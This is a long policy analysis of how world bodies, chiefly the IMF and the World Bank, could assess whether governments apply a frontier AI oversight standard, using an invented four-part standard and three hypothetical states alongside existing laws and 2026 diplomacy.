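# World bodies that could assess national compliance with frontier AI standards

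## What an assessor of national AI rules would do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, those that could pose serious risks to public safety. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, but people almost everywhere use them. A few governments may soon write common rules for them, and some organisation would then have to check whether other governments apply those rules.

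Several existing organisations could take on that work. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) already examines how countries supervise their banks, often together with the World Bank. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has far fewer members, most of them rich, but they have long examined one another. Bodies within the United Nations itself could also do the work, or governments could found a new organisation.

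A frontier AI standard is a written requirement for how governments must oversee the developers, models and data centres in their territory. The assessor is the organisation that examines whether a state meets the standard and reports the result.

### Examining governments rather than companies

Most assessments of frontier AI today cover models and the companies that make them. A tester gets access to a model, tries, for example, to get its help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and records the results. The UK's AI Security Institute and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research do this work under voluntary arrangements with developers. Evaluators have complained that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks for a test (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

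An assessor of governments would check whether a law exists, whether an authority has the staff to apply it, and whether that authority has ever used its powers. The result could differ from that of an assessment of developers. A government with no oversight would fail even if a very careful developer in its country passed, and a well-run authority can miss a dangerous model. A good grade for a government is therefore only indirect evidence that the models in its territory are safe.

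World bodies are better placed to examine governments than companies. Their members are states, their treaties bind states, and they generally cannot enter a company's premises without the host government's permission. Developers also guard their models as trade secrets, and governments increasingly treat the models as a matter of national security.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) separated three jobs that discussions of a world AI agency often conflate: setting standards, helping countries implement them, and monitoring compliance. Their definition of monitoring covers audits, evaluations, certificates and licences, and could apply to developers as well as governments. In 2023 they found some early standard-setting by the technical standards bodies ISO and IEC, but little implementation support, oversight or certification. Another proposal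 from that year was to certify whole jurisdictions, which would mean examining governments.

### A sample standard and three sample states

An invented example makes the work easier to follow. No government has proposed the text below, and the three states do not exist. The sample standard has four requirements:

1. Testers from outside the company examine every frontier model before its release.
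2. Developers report serious incidents to a public authority within 15 days.
3. A public authority is able to stop a release.
4. Security rules apply to every data centre that holds model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever copies the weights has the model.

The developer state has a company that trains frontier models. The data-centre state has no such company but hosts large data centres, which foreign firms use to run their models. The user state has neither, and its citizens, banks and hospitals use frontier models over the internet. An assessor would need quite different evidence in each state to check the same four requirements.

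| Requirement | Developer state | Data-centre state | User state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Test reports dated before each release | Little to show, unless a foreign firm trains a model there | A rule that only models tested abroad may be sold |
| Incident reports within 15 days | A log of reports from the developer | Reports from data-centre operators, for example of a theft | Reports from foreign developers, if the law reaches them |
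| Authority able to stop a release | Power over the developer itself | Power to make an operator switch a model off | Power to bar a model from the local market |
| Security of data centres with weights | Rules and inspections at the developer's sites | Rules and inspections at foreign-owned sites | Probably nothing to inspect |

Even this small standard has gaps. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and guarding the data centre is pointless once the weights are public. The standard could also be unfair to the user state, which could fail the requirement on incident reports only because a company abroad ignores its letters.

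### The steps of an assessment

An assessment starts from the written standard, but a requirement to report "serious incidents within 15 days" is too loose to grade. The assessor needs criteria that two examiners would apply in the same way. Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements: who receives the report, what event triggers the duty, how long the company has, and what happens if it does not report. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any element is missing. A usable criterion would require all four and specify whether the 15 days run from the incident or from its discovery.

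The state then sends evidence, which for the developer state means the statute, the authority's budget and staff list, its log of incident reports and the outside testers' findings. Officials write most of these files about their own work, so the assessors also visit to interview the authority's staff and, separately, the company, the testers and perhaps a few critics. They ask to see case files too, because an authority with the legal power to stop a release may never have opened a case.

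The assessor then rates the developer state, whose law and practice may merit different grades. Suppose the state has a flawless reporting statute, but only 14 of the 20 incidents in its log were reported on time. The law deserves full marks even though compliance in practice is 70 percent. The criteria must specify in advance what grade this combination earns, or the assessor and the government will end up negotiating it.

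Publishing the assessment lets other governments, investors and voters act on it, but also gives the state a reason to withhold embarrassing evidence. After publication, the assessor returns or asks for progress reports to check whether the state has fixed the problems. The consequences come last, and the assessor often does not control them. For example, a lender might charge the state more interest, or another government might restrict exports of AI chips to it.

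The Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), which began in 1999, does roughly this for financial systems. According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*, assessors examine a country's financial sector and the quality of its supervision, sometimes against international principles for bank supervisors. At the end of the last mission, they give the authorities a confidential document with recommendations. The IMF's Executive Board then discusses a final report, which the country normally publishes but may withhold.

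### The rules that exist in December 2026

The European Union has the fullest set of binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training effort. The provider of such a model must test it, including by adversarial methods, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". It can be fined for failing to do either. A code of practice gives more detail and lists risks ranging from major accidents to loss of control over a model, but it binds only the companies that signed it.

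In the United States, the relevant laws come from individual states. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, which is the source of the deadline in the sample standard. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law starts at the same time and, from 2028, will also require yearly independent audits of large developers, a first for a US state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

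These laws differ in which models they cover. California counts a model as frontier if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's strictest tier but outside California's definition. As American and Chinese officials prepared for their first AI talks of 2026, the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to begin with basic terms of this kind, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

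Companies have also made commitments, usually in frontier safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks name specific dangers and set capability thresholds that trigger further testing, and some provide for incident reports or outside assessment. They often do not state what counts as a risk or why a threshold was set where it was. The international standards are much more thorough on those points, but they were not written for frontier AI and are updated far more slowly than it develops.

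These texts place their duties mainly on companies. The EU's AI Act also requires each member state to designate competent authorities and give them adequate money and staff. But that duty applies only to EU members, and the AI Office, not the national authorities, supervises general-purpose models. None of the texts specifies how governments in general must oversee frontier developers.

### Who might write a common text

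The United States and China, the two countries with the most capable AI developers, have begun to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House and China's State Council announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, in nearly identical words (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The dialogue was to meet in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

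When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told a television interviewer that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. The agreement would not, in any case, cover how a government should supervise a civilian developer.

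Such arrangements may not last. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that an earlier US-China dialogue on AI met in Geneva in 2024 but did not continue after the American administration changed. The paper, written before the autumn summits, identifies only one concrete understanding between the two countries on AI, a 2024 affirmation that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

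The 2023 Hiroshima Process of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced the first multilateral text to single out the most advanced AI systems by capability. The text is voluntary, and China is not a member of the G7.

Britain has the most definite plan. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common global principles and standards for AI. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact and listed four "guardrails": humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers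 manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

The guardrails on disclosure and independent checks come close to the first two requirements of the sample standard, but they are still only headings, without criteria or an assessor. The British government is also putting international agreement ahead of its own AI legislation (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so it cannot yet offer a domestic statute as the model. Politically, the plan needs both the United States and China (Chatham House, *How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026).

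As of early December 2026, no agreed text binds governments outside the EU on how they oversee frontier AI. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues describe it as the only binding international treaty on AI, but it covers AI systems in general and creates no duty specific to general-purpose models.

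If a frontier AI standard is written, a small group of states will probably write it without the rest of the world. Even the G20 has only 19 countries plus the European Union and the African Union. A standard from such a group would need a body with wide membership through which it could reach everyone else.

### What governments have built so far

An assessor would depend heavily on what it found in each country. The best evidence on this comes from an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions that are influential in AI policy but host no frontier developer. The sample includes France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Peru, counts the European Union as one jurisdiction, and excludes the United States and China. Five researchers read statutes, decrees, guidance and strategies published up to July 30, 2026, and coded each relevant provision under four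 headings: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and incident reporting. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

The paper identifies 101 relevant instruments with 382 provisions, of which only 22 percent are in binding law. The instruments name 144 ministries, regulators and other public bodies with some role in overseeing AI. Nearly four in five of these bodies existed before they took on AI work. Only nine are classed as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, the safety institutes of the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, have no enforcement powers.

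The researchers then counted every named safety or evaluation institute, which added those of Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. None of the added institutes can enforce anything. Eleven jurisdictions have some body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

Set against the sample standard, the study gives bleak results:

- On outside testing, the researchers found 136 provisions about evaluating or verifying AI. Six are in binding law, and 90 allow or expect the party under examination to test itself. Even the EU's duty on model providers does not require an outside tester. The study wavers on South Korea: its abstract denies that any jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers, while its detailed findings list a Korean article that does.
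- On incident reports, EU law is the only law in the sample that binds model providers to report serious incidents. The EU's own duty for general-purpose models has no number of days attached.
- On stopping a release, the British institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot compel a change to any of them. Unless some other authority has that power, the country now proposing a world compact would fail this requirement.
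- On data-centre security the study has no figures, since the subject lies outside its four headings. Britain has a bill before Parliament that would bring data centres under its cybersecurity rules.

The study records what texts require and what powers a body holds on paper. It does not show whether officials use those powers, or whether an institute has enough staff and money to do its job. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert interviewed for the study said that Japanese firms take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and government purchasing rules add commercial pressure. An assessor working only from statutes would give Japan a low rating, perhaps wrongly. In South Korea, the only channel for reporting serious AI incidents runs through the financial supervisor, under voluntary guidelines, so an assessor who met only the AI officials would miss it.

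In most countries, an assessor would currently find little enforcement to grade. It could establish which authority is responsible, what its legal powers are, how many of its staff understand frontier models, and whether developers answer its letters. This would be closer to a survey of capacity than a compliance audit. The twenty governments in the sample were chosen deliberately, not at random, so the percentages can't be generalized to other governments, many of which have fewer resources.

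### Four tests for a candidate

An organisation's mandate is its legal authority, under its founding treaty and its members' decisions, to do a given task. In the leading case, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice in 1993 whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, in its advisory opinion *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons in Armed Conflict* (1996).

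The judges accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. But the question was whether using them is lawful, and the health effects are the same either way. States give each international organisation limited powers for a particular purpose, which the Court called the principle of speciality. A specialised agency may act only within its function. An organisation can also have implied powers, which its treaty does not state but its work requires. A majority vote of its members does not give it a power it lacks.

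A candidate passes the test of mandate if its treaty, fairly read, covers the assessment of AI oversight and its members have decided that it should do the work. If the treaty does not cover this, the members would have to amend it. Some overlap between the candidate's subject and frontier models is not enough. The WHO, for example, could presumably study how hospitals would cope with a pathogen designed with AI, but it would need an argument that its function extends to assessing whether a government can stop the release of a model.

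Universality means how many states, and which ones, belong to an organisation and submit to its assessments. Membership and submission can differ widely. The FSAP is compulsory only for countries with systemically important financial sectors, and the Slovak Republic was examined in 2007 and not again until 2025. For frontier AI, which states take part matters more than how many. An assessor with 150 members would still miss most of the risk if the states that host the developers and the main data centres did not take part.

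An organisation has technical competence if it has the staff, access and methods to judge whether a state's oversight of frontier AI works. It need not be able to test a model itself, but its staff must be able to recognise a poor test when a national authority shows them one, which takes experience that AI companies also pay for. Access is probably harder to get than expertise, because governments are least willing to give foreigners the most important evidence, such as unpublished test results or a data centre's security plan.

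An assessor's leverage over a state is what the state stands to lose from a poor assessment or gain from a good one. It varies between states even when the assessor and the grade are the same. A state that mainly uses AI may want loans or technical help, and would fix its laws to get them. A state that hosts data centres might lose foreign investors to other countries after a bad report on security. A state that develops the models has the least to fear, because the other two depend on them.

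## The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries that run short of foreign currency and examines the economic policies of all its members, whether they borrow or not. It has 191 members, including the United States and China. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is absent from the Fund, as it is from nearly every other world body.

Fund staff also spend a good deal of time applying rules that other organisations wrote. They assess bank supervisors against the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's principles, and governments against the Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering rules. A club's frontier AI standard would have to enter the Fund's work the same way, as a standard written elsewhere that Fund staff apply.

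### From the treaty to the published report

Article IV of the Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, commits members to aim their policies at orderly growth and reasonably stable prices, and not to manipulate exchange rates. The Fund monitors whether they comply, and members must consult with it and give it the information it needs. The Fund calls this work surveillance and carries it out mainly through Article IV consultations, which most members go through every year.

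A team of Fund economists spends a week or two in the country and meets the finance ministry, the central bank, and usually some banks, employers and unions. The team then writes a report that contains advice but no grade. The report goes to the Executive Board, whose 25 directors together represent all member countries. After the Board has considered it, the government receives a summary of the directors' views. The Fund needs the government's consent to publish the staff report, which Georgia gave in June 2026, according to GBC's *IMF approves de-dollarization of Georgia’s economy*.

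Most of a consultation concerns debt, budgets and exchange rates, but it already covers some rules set by other bodies. The IMF's announcement of its 2026 consultation with Algeria, for example, lists measures against money laundering alongside public debt and state-owned banks.

The FSAP examines the financial sector in more depth. It was voluntary for all members until 2010, when the Board made its stability assessment a compulsory part of Article IV surveillance for members with systemically important financial sectors. These members undergo an assessment every five or ten years, depending on how far trouble in their financial systems could spread abroad. The compulsory list had 29 jurisdictions from 2013, and the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021) extended it to 47. Other members take part only if they ask. The IMF notes that Azerbaijan, Moldova, Oman and Uzbekistan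 recently did so.

The IMF puts a country on its compulsory assessment list because the country's financial sector is large and well connected. A similar list for frontier AI would need a different criterion, perhaps the amount of computing power in a country, and the two lists would not match.

Fund staff and a country's authorities agree on the scope of a review before the first visit, including any outside standard it will use. Staff can grade the country against every principle in a standard or review only the parts that look risky. In the recent round, they planned full assessments of Oman's bank supervision against the Basel Core Principles and of French insurance supervision against the equivalent principles for insurers. Oman asked for its assessment even though it has no seat on the Basel Committee, which writes the bank principles and draws its members from 28 jurisdictions.

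Fund staff cannot adopt a new standard on their own authority. In the 2021 review, the Fund's directors endorsed the Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes as the benchmark for how countries deal with failing insurers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, wrote the text. The endorsement allowed staff to assess Fund members against it, although most members had no part in drafting it. The directors would need to make a similar decision before staff could use a frontier AI standard.

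The rest of the procedure takes most of a year. According to the IMF's 2025 announcement, Fund teams visited Canada in October and November 2024 and again in February 2025, they finished their report on July 1, and the Board passed it on July 18. The directors did not meet to discuss it because they used the lapse-of-time procedure, under which a report passes unless a director asks for a meeting before a deadline.

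In later consultations, the Fund checks what countries have done about the recommendations. In its 2026 consultation with Saudi Arabia, it noted progress on those from a 2024 FSAP, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *IMF Commends SAMA's Monetary Management and Saudi Financial Sector Resilience*. When Portugal's compulsory assessment ended in June 2026, the country's central bank promised to take the recommendations into account in its future work (Lusa, *Portugal*, 2026). In surveys for the 2021 review, governments reported that they carried out a high share of the recommendations and named domestic politics as the main obstacle to the rest. Because governments were assessing themselves, the true share may be lower.

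The programme is also slow. In the years before the 2021 review, the Fund completed 12 to 14 assessments a year, at about 3 percent of its direct spending. At that pace, assessing all 191 members once would take some 15 years, while AI developers replace their models within months. An assessor of AI oversight could accept long intervals if it judged only laws and institutions, but it would need more frequent checks to find out whether an authority had kept up with the models.

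### The evaluation of Austria

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members, writes the global rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The Fund's Board added those rules to its list of usable standards on a trial basis in 2002 and made the work permanent two years later. Officials from other countries carry out most FATF evaluations. Fund staff lead a few, including the evaluation of Austria, which the FATF's members adopted in February 2026.

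Fund staff led the examination of Austria, using the FATF's rules and method. The FATF's members then discussed the report and adopted it as their own. It went through a further check for quality and consistency with reports on other countries before publication, which FATF (2026) planned for April or May. The evaluation covered Austria's compliance with the written rules and its results against criminals. Results carry more weight in the current round than before. If the evaluators find important weaknesses, a country gets a list of actions to complete within three years.

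The IMF's *Austria*, the July 2026 report of the country's Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), lists money laundering among its subjects.

A club of AI powers could copy this arrangement, keeping control of the criteria and the final grade while the Fund provides staff with experience of examining governments. The Austrian case is encouraging because examiners who answer to the Fund's 191 members assessed a country against a small group's rules.

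The precedent is weaker in other respects. Criminals launder money through banks, and Fund staff already know the people who supervise banks. The FATF had a detailed method and decades of earlier evaluations to calibrate it. It also publishes lists of countries with serious failings, so the pressure on them does not have to come from the Fund. Frontier AI has no agreed method yet, and the officials responsible for it mostly work in ministries that the Fund seldom visits.

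### Whether frontier AI is macro-critical

Every Article IV consultation covers exchange rates, monetary policy, public finances and the financial sector. The Fund takes up another subject only if it is "macro-critical", meaning that it significantly affects, or could affect, a member's economic stability or its balance of payments. This condition dates from a 2012 Board decision, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026). Under the present treaty, the Fund could assess AI oversight only if the subject met this condition.

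Climate change is the best guide to how a new subject enters the Fund's work. The Fund published its first working paper on a climate-related issue in 1990 and its first climate strategy in 2021. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, staff judge country by country whether climate issues are macro-critical. The strategy named 60 vulnerable countries where adapting to climate change seemed macro-critical, and it treated managing the shift away from fossil fuels as macro-critical for almost every member. Frontier AI could split in the same way, with outside testing macro-critical for the few states that have developers and dependence on foreign models macro-critical for nearly every member.

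The argument that frontier AI qualifies starts with cyberattacks. Advanced models can find and exploit software flaws faster than people can repair them. Kristalina Georgieva, the Fund's managing director, warned in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that a major attack on payments, trading or access to deposits could cause immediate losses and damage confidence. Banks also depend on the same few models and cloud providers, so a single weakness could hit many of them at once.

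Writing as chair of the FSB, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey made a similar case in a letter to G20 finance ministers on August 31, 2026. He wrote that cyber risk was the most immediate concern and that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to Phoebe Seers of Reuters. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes the letter's claim that these risks "will not respect national borders". Bailey also urged authorities to support safe release and deployment of models "on a global basis", according to the FSB's 2026 summary.

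Investment gives the Fund another reason to look at AI. Georgieva pointed out that the largest cloud companies accounted for 10 percent of new investment-grade bonds by October 2026, up from less than 1 percent two years earlier. If the AI boom ends badly, the losses could spread to every country whose investors hold those assets. It would be hard to deny that AI is macro-critical in this sense, at least for the United States.

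But the argument mainly supports financial remedies. Georgieva recommended capital requirements, limits on concentrated lending and resilience tests for banks. A bank supervisor can require these measures without knowing whether anyone tested the model that an attacker used. Georgieva promised the Fund's help "within our core macroeconomic mandate", and the FSB is considering only steps within its own mandate and expertise.

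Outside testing is the harder case. A model that is very good at breaking into computers threatens banks from the day it is released, so the danger can only be caught in time by testing the model before then. Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, cited Bailey's warning and called for independent tests against agreed thresholds before any release. On this reading, a government that allows the release of untested models endangers other countries' financial systems, so the Fund has good reason to ask about testing.

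The Fund could study how a dangerous AI release would affect banks, but that would not make it competent to assess the rules on releases. The World Health Organization's request for an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons failed on the same ground, the principle of speciality. Article IV also requires the principles of surveillance to respect members' domestic social and political policies, and a government could well describe its AI laws as such policies.

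The Fund's present mandate probably covers cyber incidents at banks and the security of data centres that banks rely on. It might extend to tests for cyber capabilities. Extending it to tests for loss of control over a model, or to a government's power to stop a release on those grounds, would be very hard because loss of control is further from the Fund's purpose. Loss of control could do enormous economic damage, but so could a war or a pandemic, and the Fund does not inspect arsenals or laboratories.

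### American pressure and the two reviews

The Fund would be taking on this work while its largest shareholder, the United States, wants it to do less. In April 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused it of mission creep, saying it spent too much time and money on climate change, gender and social issues. His list did not include frontier AI, where American officials have a slightly different objection. Treasury Undersecretary Erin Browne argued in October 2026 that the Fund was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to AI as a possible boost to the economy, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026).

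In October 2026, the Fund's members disagreed over what to call AI in the statement of its steering committee. The American government wanted its own term, "super intelligence", and Germany's finance minister said he would keep saying artificial intelligence. The final text referred to "advanced intelligence technologies", according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026). It still warned that their uncertain impact could make economies and financial systems more vulnerable. The committee's April 2026 statement had used the ordinary name and listed AI among the systemic risks that the Fund should watch more closely.

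AsiaOne reported that Georgieva thought governments were badly placed to oversee such a changeable industry and considered self-regulation appropriate, with the involvement of countries that have large AI sectors, such as the United States, China and India. Her view does not help the case for the Fund as an assessor of governments, because it would have little to examine if they left oversight to the companies. At the same meetings, Bailey was more hopeful than he had been a month earlier that countries would agree on testing standards.

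Two reviews will set the limits of the IMF's role for the next several years. The Comprehensive Surveillance Review covers Article IV work and is to set priorities for five years. According to the IMF's work programme for the 2027 financial year, this review will also propose principles for engagement in "non-traditional areas". The Board is to complete the other review, of the FSAP, in the same period. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) predicted that the surveillance review would come before the October meetings and listed AI among the emerging areas in question. No results from either review appear to have been published so far.

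Recent Board discussions suggest how far it might support work on AI. When directors discussed long-term public spending in December 2025, they wanted macro-criticality and selectivity to guide the surveillance review, and stressed cooperation with other institutions where the Fund has limited expertise, according to Business Report (2025). Both points count against a large AI programme. The Board was more open to new subjects when it responded to the 2026 climate evaluation. According to *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) by the Bretton Woods Project, a watchdog group, most directors wanted to preserve the Fund's climate work despite the American administration's growing hostility to climate action, and only a few questioned whether that work had crowded out the core mandate.

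At the 2025 annual meetings, China called for stronger IMF surveillance of how one country's policies affect others, with American tariffs in mind, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair’s statement analysis Annual Meetings 2025* (2025). It is unclear whether China would welcome the same scrutiny of its AI developers.

### What Fund staff know about AI

The Fund's best-known tool for comparing countries on AI is the AI Preparedness Index, which it published in 2024 for 174 economies. The index scores each economy from 0 to 1 using four components: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Staff calculate the scores from statistics and surveys, mostly from other organisations, so they don't need to visit the countries.

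*Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (Gundani, 2025) reports that Georgieva presented the index as a way to help countries judge their readiness to use AI for inclusive growth. The index suits that purpose. For example, the Fund concluded from it that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries.

Even the index's regulation component has little to do with frontier AI. It reflects how well a country's laws adapt to digital business and how effective its government is in general. The index has no item for any of the sample standard's four requirements: outside testing, incident reports, the power to stop a release and the security of model weights. A government could fail all four and still improve its score by laying fibre-optic cable. The United States scored 0.77 in the first edition, among the highest results, without any federal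 law on frontier models.

The Fund's research on AI in supervision concerns financial supervisors' own use of AI. *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities* (Bains, Conde and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for managing such projects. The method addresses the risk of biased or unexplainable results and the need for clear responsibilities and adequate resources. It could help a supervisor who plans to screen bank data with AI, but it offers little help to an official who has to decide whether a developer's safety tests were sound.

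The Fund does have relevant skill in judging supervisors. The Basel Core Principles cover whether an authority has clear powers, independence from politicians, enough staff and the will to act against a bank. Much the same questions apply to an authority that oversees AI developers, and Fund staff know how to assess what an authority does in practice as well as what its statute says. Their assessments have also moved closer to technology. The FSAP has widened its coverage of non-bank lenders, crypto-assets and cyber risk, according to the IMF's spring 2026 policy agenda, and the recent assessment of China was to include the supervision of large technology firms active in finance.

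The Fund would still need people who can recognise a poor model test. It already hires outside experts, often former bank supervisors, for missions under its Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), and it could similarly borrow staff from AI safety institutes. But most people with this expertise work for the governments that would write the standard or the companies that would be subject to it. A country that had no part in writing the standard might reasonably object to an examiner on loan from one that did.

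### Loans and votes

The Fund has the most influence over governments that borrow from it. It pays most loans in instalments, and the Board reviews the borrower's progress before releasing the next one, which gives borrowers a reason to take the staff's advice seriously. On June 5, 2026, the Board completed Nepal's Article IV consultation together with the final review of the country's loan, which made $42.9 million available, according to Diplomat Nepal's *IMF Executive Board Concludes 2026 Article IV Consultation with Nepal* (2026).

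Loan conditions bind only borrowers, however, and the United States and China have not borrowed from the Fund for decades, so the Fund would have the most leverage over countries with little frontier AI development to oversee. Even for borrowers, the Fund's guidelines limit conditions to measures critical to the loan's goals. Staff would find it hard to argue that a poor country with no AI developer must regulate frontier models to repay its debts.

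When the Fund criticises states that don't borrow from it, they risk only embarrassment and perhaps a worse reputation with investors. Martin Mühleisen, who used to run the Fund's strategy department, argued in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* (2026) that the Fund has the right tools for surveillance but softens its findings in internal clearance, so that they seldom reach its public statements. His examples include the 2026 consultations with the United States and China. If he is right about economic policy, the Fund's speciality, the Fund is unlikely to give a blunt public verdict on American or Chinese AI oversight.

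Whether the Fund could get a wider mandate also depends on its members' votes. A member's votes depend mostly on its quota, the sum it commits to the Fund, which reflects the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes and China about 6 percent. The Board can take most decisions by a simple majority of the votes cast, though directors nearly always look for consensus. The largest decisions need 85 percent of all votes, so the United States is the only member that can block them alone.

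Changing the quotas requires 85 percent of the votes, so it cannot be done without American consent. The members agreed on a general increase in 2023, but the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair’s summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) noted that the United States had not ratified it by April 2026. Amending the IMF's treaty requires the same 85 percent and the approval of three-fifths of the members.

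How much power the United States has over a frontier AI mandate depends on how the IMF adopts it. A new article on AI oversight would need American consent. A Board decision that such oversight is macro-critical, or that staff may use a certain standard, would formally need only a majority. The other members could in theory outvote the United States and send a team to examine its AI laws, but it is hard to imagine them doing so, or the team learning much.

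### The sample standard in an Article IV consultation

In the hypothetical developer state, the Fund's team would start at the finance ministry and the central bank. Its report would already cover AI at length, because AI drives investment, share prices and electricity demand. To add the sample standard, the team would have to argue that weak oversight of the developer threatens the country's economic stability. If the government accepted that argument, the team would also meet the authority in charge of AI.

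An IMF team could usefully read the statute to confirm that the authority has the power to stop a release. It could also count the incident reports, and might find that only 14 of 20 arrived within 15 days. But the team's economists would naturally then ask how many of the incidents affected banks, and the team might well leave out the others.

The IMF would probably have to take the government's word on outside testing. Article VIII of the IMF's treaty lets members withhold details that would disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. Because the state has only one frontier developer, almost any detail about its tests would disclose that company's affairs. The same exemption covers the security plan for the developer's data centre.

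The IMF would have a stronger basis for involvement in the data-centre state, because its data centres are a large part of its economy and may also run local banks' computers. A Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) review could examine the operators as critical suppliers to those banks, asking about power failures, break-ins and recovery plans. Physical security at the site would also protect any model weights stored there. But stealing a copy of the weights without disrupting anything else would barely affect the country's output or payments, so the team would have no particular reason to ask about that risk.

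In the user state, the IMF team might find that all the large banks rely on the same two foreign models. It would probably advise the central bank to map this dependence and rehearse an outage. If the country had an IMF loan, the government would take the advice seriously. The team could also ask whether the country has a way to bar an untested model from its market, but it could not establish whether anyone had tested the models, since the evidence would be in the developer state.

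Each team would write a few paragraphs on AI in a long report about the economy. The government could ask the Fund to delete market-sensitive passages before publication, or refuse to publish the report. The Fund doesn't grade countries in Article IV reports, so a club that wanted to make chip exports depend on compliance would have to grade countries itself, using whatever text was published.

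## The World Bank

The World Bank lends to developing countries for roads, schools and power grids, and for changes in policy. It has 189 members, nearly the same countries as the IMF, and the United States is the largest shareholder in both. Unlike an IMF loan, a World Bank loan does not usually follow a crisis, and a government can qualify for one by passing laws. The Bank is therefore well placed to lend to governments in return for adopting a frontier AI standard.

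Two of the World Bank's instruments are relevant. A diagnostic compares a country's laws and institutions with a benchmark. A development policy loan provides money for a government's budget after the government has completed reforms agreed with the Bank.

### How an AI law could earn a loan

The Bank calls these reforms prior actions, which its *Development Policy Financing (DPF)* defines as the policy and institutional steps critical to a programme's objectives. *World Bank Development Policy Operations* (2026), a public dataset, lists 11,628 of them from the 2004 to 2024 financial years. About a third concern the central agencies of government, mostly on economic and budget policy. No AI law seems to have been a prior action so far, but the procedure could accommodate one.

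Suppose the user state wants $300 million for a programme to expand its digital economy. Bank staff would begin with a diagnostic and might find that no authority is responsible for AI. They would then negotiate a short list of prior actions with the finance ministry. One might require parliament to pass an AI law, or only require the cabinet to send parliament a bill, which ministers can promise more safely. Staff would describe the programme, its expected results and their appraisal of it in a Program Document. They would also check, with help from the IMF, that the country's economic policy is sound.

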